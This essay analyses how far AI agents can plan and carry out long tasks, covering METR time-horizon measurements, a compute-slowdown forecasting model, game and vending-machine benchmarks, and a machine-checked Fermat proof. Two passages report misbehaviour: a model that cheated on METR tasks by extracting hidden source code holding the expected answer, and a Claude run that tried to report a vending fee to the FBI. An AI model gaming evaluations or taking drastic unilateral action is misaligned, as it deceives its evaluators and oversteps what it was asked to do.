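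A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents usually work several times faster than people do on the tasks they can complete. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

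METR also excludes tasks that are long only because they contain many separate pieces. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem, which requires replanning. However, both the people and the agents start without the background knowledge an employee would have, and the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

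### The horizons of 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year soon looked too low. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and often had only estimates of how long people take to do them. When a model solves nearly all of them, there is little evidence of where its success rate would drop to 50%.

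In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

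Small decisions in the analysis also matter more once models solve most of the tasks. In a March technical note, METR (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of the trend is much better established than any one model's horizon.

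METR responded in November with a larger test that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check, but thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

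The time horizons quoted for the strongest models of autumn 2026 are partly extrapolations. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites one that uses scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate what METR would measure. The estimate for the best model as of 1 September is 26.7 hours at 80% success. If the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons were the same as GPT-5's, its 50% horizon would be about 146 hours, far beyond what METR's earlier tasks could measure.

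The trend has also sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on an earlier update of METR's tasks, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to the rapid increase in reinforcement learning, and expects the trend to slow in 2026 or 2027, once that training uses a large share of compute.

### What happens to the trend if compute slows

A lab that increases its compute gets larger training runs and more experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled both effects in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They started from two trends. Between 2019 and 2025, METR's 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's total compute for research and development grew steadily at nearly the same rate.

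They assume that the horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of the lab's methods. F can be any smooth function. A second equation describes where better methods come from:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of the equation because this keeps the mathematics simple, and because they think it plausible that labs are short of compute to test ideas rather than people to think of them.

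If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A soon settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. For example, if λ/β is 1 and a lab triples its experimental compute every year, its methods become three times as efficient every year. If its compute grows only 1.7-fold a year, half the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, its methods also become 1.7 times as efficient every year.

The growth rate of the horizon is then

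growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay fixed. If experiments and training each take a constant share of the lab's compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and the equation becomes

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

Both the horizon and total compute grew at constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. γ can stay constant over a wide range only if the horizon follows a power law in effective compute. Under this model, halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves that of the horizon.

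#### A test with fixed methods

Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but were built with nearly the same methods, so they are among the few examples of scaling with methods held fixed. The researchers measured the Llama models' horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and also estimated horizons from other benchmarks.

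On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope shared by every model family and benchmark explained 90.6% of the remaining variation in the 30 data points. The line flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps partly because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same text, which left the largest with too little text for its size. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 94.9%. The researchers don't consider the result decisive, because it comes from only two families and some flattening remained after the correction.

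They then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, a model would complete half of all month-long tasks in 2033, instead of in 2029 if compute had kept to its old trend. The delay for 80% success on these tasks is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown begins.

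Horizons have already grown faster than the seven-month doubling trend. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 137 minutes. At the old rate, the best model six months later would have reached about 4.1 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its confidence interval is 5.3 hours.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each tenfold increase in task length adds the same difficulty. Two-minute and 30-minute tasks were nearly equally hard for AI, so going from three to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The trend that Whitfill and colleagues extrapolated includes this easy stretch, which may have made the returns to compute look better than they will be for longer tasks.

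#### How much compute would do alone

Forecasting progress with fixed methods requires an estimate of γ, which we can't get from the historical trend alone. Compute and methods improved together at steady rates, so a large effect of compute with slow progress in methods would fit the data as well as a small effect with fast progress.

Whitfill and colleagues' comparison of model families suggests that methods became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If the horizon and compute each grew about 3.3-fold a year, γ is log 3.3 / (log 3.3 + log 3.5), or 0.49. The table also includes other rates of progress, such as the twofold to fiftyfold a year that Anson Ho has suggested for methods and data together. Every row reproduces the same trend from 2019 to 2025.

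| Yearly gain from better methods | γ | Horizon with 100× compute | Horizon with 1,000× compute | A 12-hour horizon becomes, with 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.63 | 18 times as long | 78 times | 23 working weeks |
| 3.5× | 0.49 | 10 times | 30 times | 9 weeks |
| 10× | 0.34 | 5 times | 10 times | 3 weeks |
| 50× | 0.23 | 3 times | 5 times | 1.5 weeks |

The row for 3.5× has the best support because it rests on models built with the same methods. If methods keep improving as they did while compute grows, a thousandfold increase instead lengthens the horizon about a thousandfold, from 12 hours to six working years. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from whether a forecaster counts the discoveries that the additional experiments make possible.

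Discoveries also depend less closely on compute than the model assumes. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold. If AI agents can do research that used to need people, better methods may arrive faster than compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues' model explicitly rules out the possibility that AI researchers keep accelerating progress without more hardware.

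METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. AI agents' work also isn't fully independent of compute, because the agents need compute to run.

### Pokémon and games without a walkthrough

Games can test planning without requiring much specialist knowledge, and it is easy to see when a player is stuck. In May 2025, soon after Erdil and Barnett had puzzled over Claude's troubles in Mt Moon, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first language model to finish *Pokémon Blue*. According to Google's technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, that run took 813 hours and a second took 406.5 hours. A person usually takes 25 to 30 hours, though the model spent much of its time thinking between button presses.

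Gemini had a lot of help from software written by Joel Zhang, a developer who didn't work for Google. The software took information from the game's memory, gave the model a map in text form and regularly condensed the record of what had happened. The model could also hand problems to other copies of itself, one with instructions for finding routes and another for boulder-pushing puzzles. Zhang improved this software between the two runs, so the halved time wasn't due to the model alone.

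The game's fame both helped and hurt Gemini. In a later remake, the player has to give a thirsty guard some tea. *Pokémon Blue* has no such item, but Gemini sometimes spent many hours looking for it. Google's report also notes that once the record of play grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the model tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans, so more memory didn't automatically improve its planning.

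GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* in about 6,500 steps in August 2025, while the older o3 had taken about 18,000. But neither run passes Erdil's test, which requires a game without a walkthrough. The game is from the 1990s, and fans have described every room of it online.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is much closer to what Erdil had in mind. The player sees a coloured grid and has to work out, without instructions, what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Later levels add new rules. People can solve all the games, but the leading models scored below 1% at launch.

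That score exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it depends on the square of the player's efficiency. If a person needs 10 actions for a level and a model needs 100, the model gets (10 / 100)² = 1% for it. A model that eventually wins by trying everything gets almost no credit. That is reasonable for a test of planning in unfamiliar settings, where hundreds of mistakes would often be too many. The scoring also limits how much compute can help, since a model may think for any length of time before each action, but extra compute doesn't give it more actions.

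In March 2026 the models were still failing a fair version of Erdil's test. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 came out later, and their launch scores provide little information about them.

### Running a vending machine

Business simulations test whether an agent can keep a plan going for months of simulated time. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine. Each model had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee, none of which is hard. The model could process only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, so the surrounding software supplied notes and a searchable memory.

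Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the simulation ended with $844. Claude's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In a typical failure, a model assumed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, tried to stock the machine, and then misread the error. In one run, Claude treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The failures weren't clearly linked to when the model's visible history filled up, so a longer memory wouldn't obviously have prevented them.

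The planning in these runs was not robust. When something small went wrong, the model explained it incorrectly and built further plans on that explanation without checking it. People make this kind of mistake too, but a shopkeeper whose new stock hasn't arrived usually checks the delivery date.

Models improved considerably on Vending-Bench 2, a harder version that covers a full year and also starts with $500. Gemini 3 Pro ended with about $5,500 in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in early 2026. By then models could mostly keep the business going, but they made far less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy would earn.

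### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

AI agents succeed at much longer tasks when a program can check every piece of the work. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under a single researcher.

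Andrew Wiles completed the original proof in the 1990s with help from Richard Taylor, but it relies on a large amount of earlier mathematics. A proof checker has to verify every result the proof uses, so someone has to write all of that mathematics in a formal language. The agents had to break this job into parts, work on many of them at once and fit the results together. A single wrong definition in the foundations can spoil much of the work that depends on it.

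This is strong evidence that AI systems can carry out plans far longer than the 16 hours that METR's earlier tasks could measure. It is weaker evidence that they can find their own approach to an unsolved problem, because mathematicians had already found the approach used here. The agents also had a proof checker that showed at every stage whether a piece was correct, and a failed attempt used up only time and compute. Few projects have such frequent checks, which greatly reduce the work that has to be repeated after a mistake.

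With a checker this reliable and a thousand times more compute, a lab could attempt much larger projects of the same kind without any new method. How much larger depends on how much of the work agents can do in parallel, since adding agents doesn't help when they have to wait for each other's results.

### Choosing what to try next

Researchers also need to decide which experiments are worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* isolates that decision by having a model design experiments and draw conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent always runs the experiments. A model therefore can't do better just by writing better code.

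Claude Opus 4.5's successors have improved at this quickly. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, a gain of about tenfold by October 2026.

In this setting, better planning and more compute can replace each other directly. A lab whose model plans experiments ten times as efficiently gets as much from one chip as it used to from ten. But successive models differ in both training compute and methods, so the trend can't show which improved their planning. The tasks also give results soon enough for a model to learn from one experiment before choosing the next, which isn't true of most research outside computing.

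### When nobody can score the work automatically

Models do less well when success depends on judgement. In one part of METR's new test, models designed evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another part, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. Still, METR described the designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

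OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures from the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Success varies so much by type of task that an overall average hides most of the difference.

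High reliability is much harder to reach. Naam compares the extrapolated METR horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success with figures from inside two companies. It is 133 times as long as OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times as long as Google's, which implies 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Comparing each company's figure with the estimate for the same model, instead of the estimate for the best model from any company, reduces the ratios to 33 and 41.

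Some failures may come from the tasks rather than the agents. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible as given. If one in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to score 80% overall. Anthropic has not released comparable data, and its agents could be better.

If the two OpenAI figures describe the same models, success falls only from 80% to 46% as tasks grow from 12 minutes to about three hours. On GPT-5's curve, success would fall from 80% to 31% over the same 15-fold increase in length. OpenAI's agents therefore fail at many quite short tasks and succeed at many long ones, so something other than length must explain many of the failures. Missing context and unclear goals are obvious candidates, and more compute would not directly fix either.

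If these horizons grew with compute as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, with γ at 0.49, a hundredfold increase would lengthen OpenAI's 12 minutes to 1.9 hours, and a thousandfold increase would lengthen it to 5.9 hours. Nobody has tested whether real work follows the same curve. Spending the compute on the agents' working time would also get expensive. Udinmwen reports that some researchers already run up agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day, and a thousand times that is $23 million a day.

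Epoch AI made a smaller and more direct comparison in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met its standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index. A model can help a great deal without meeting that standard, but a person still has to find the weak parts of its work, which gets harder as the work gets longer.

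These results fit well with the "growing chasm" that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe between checkable and open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning helps explain the gap because it needs scores, and the value of a research direction may become clear only after two years. To use a thousand times more compute on such work, a lab would have to find an earlier sign of success for the model to learn from.

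Whether the gap will keep growing is less certain. TasteVal and METR's evaluation-design task both involve choices that used to look like a matter of human taste, and models have improved at both within a year. If practice on checkable tasks carries over to other work after a delay, more compute will eventually help with both. METR's Matt Putz expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify, so the labs may have the compute before anyone can measure well how it affects this kind of planning.
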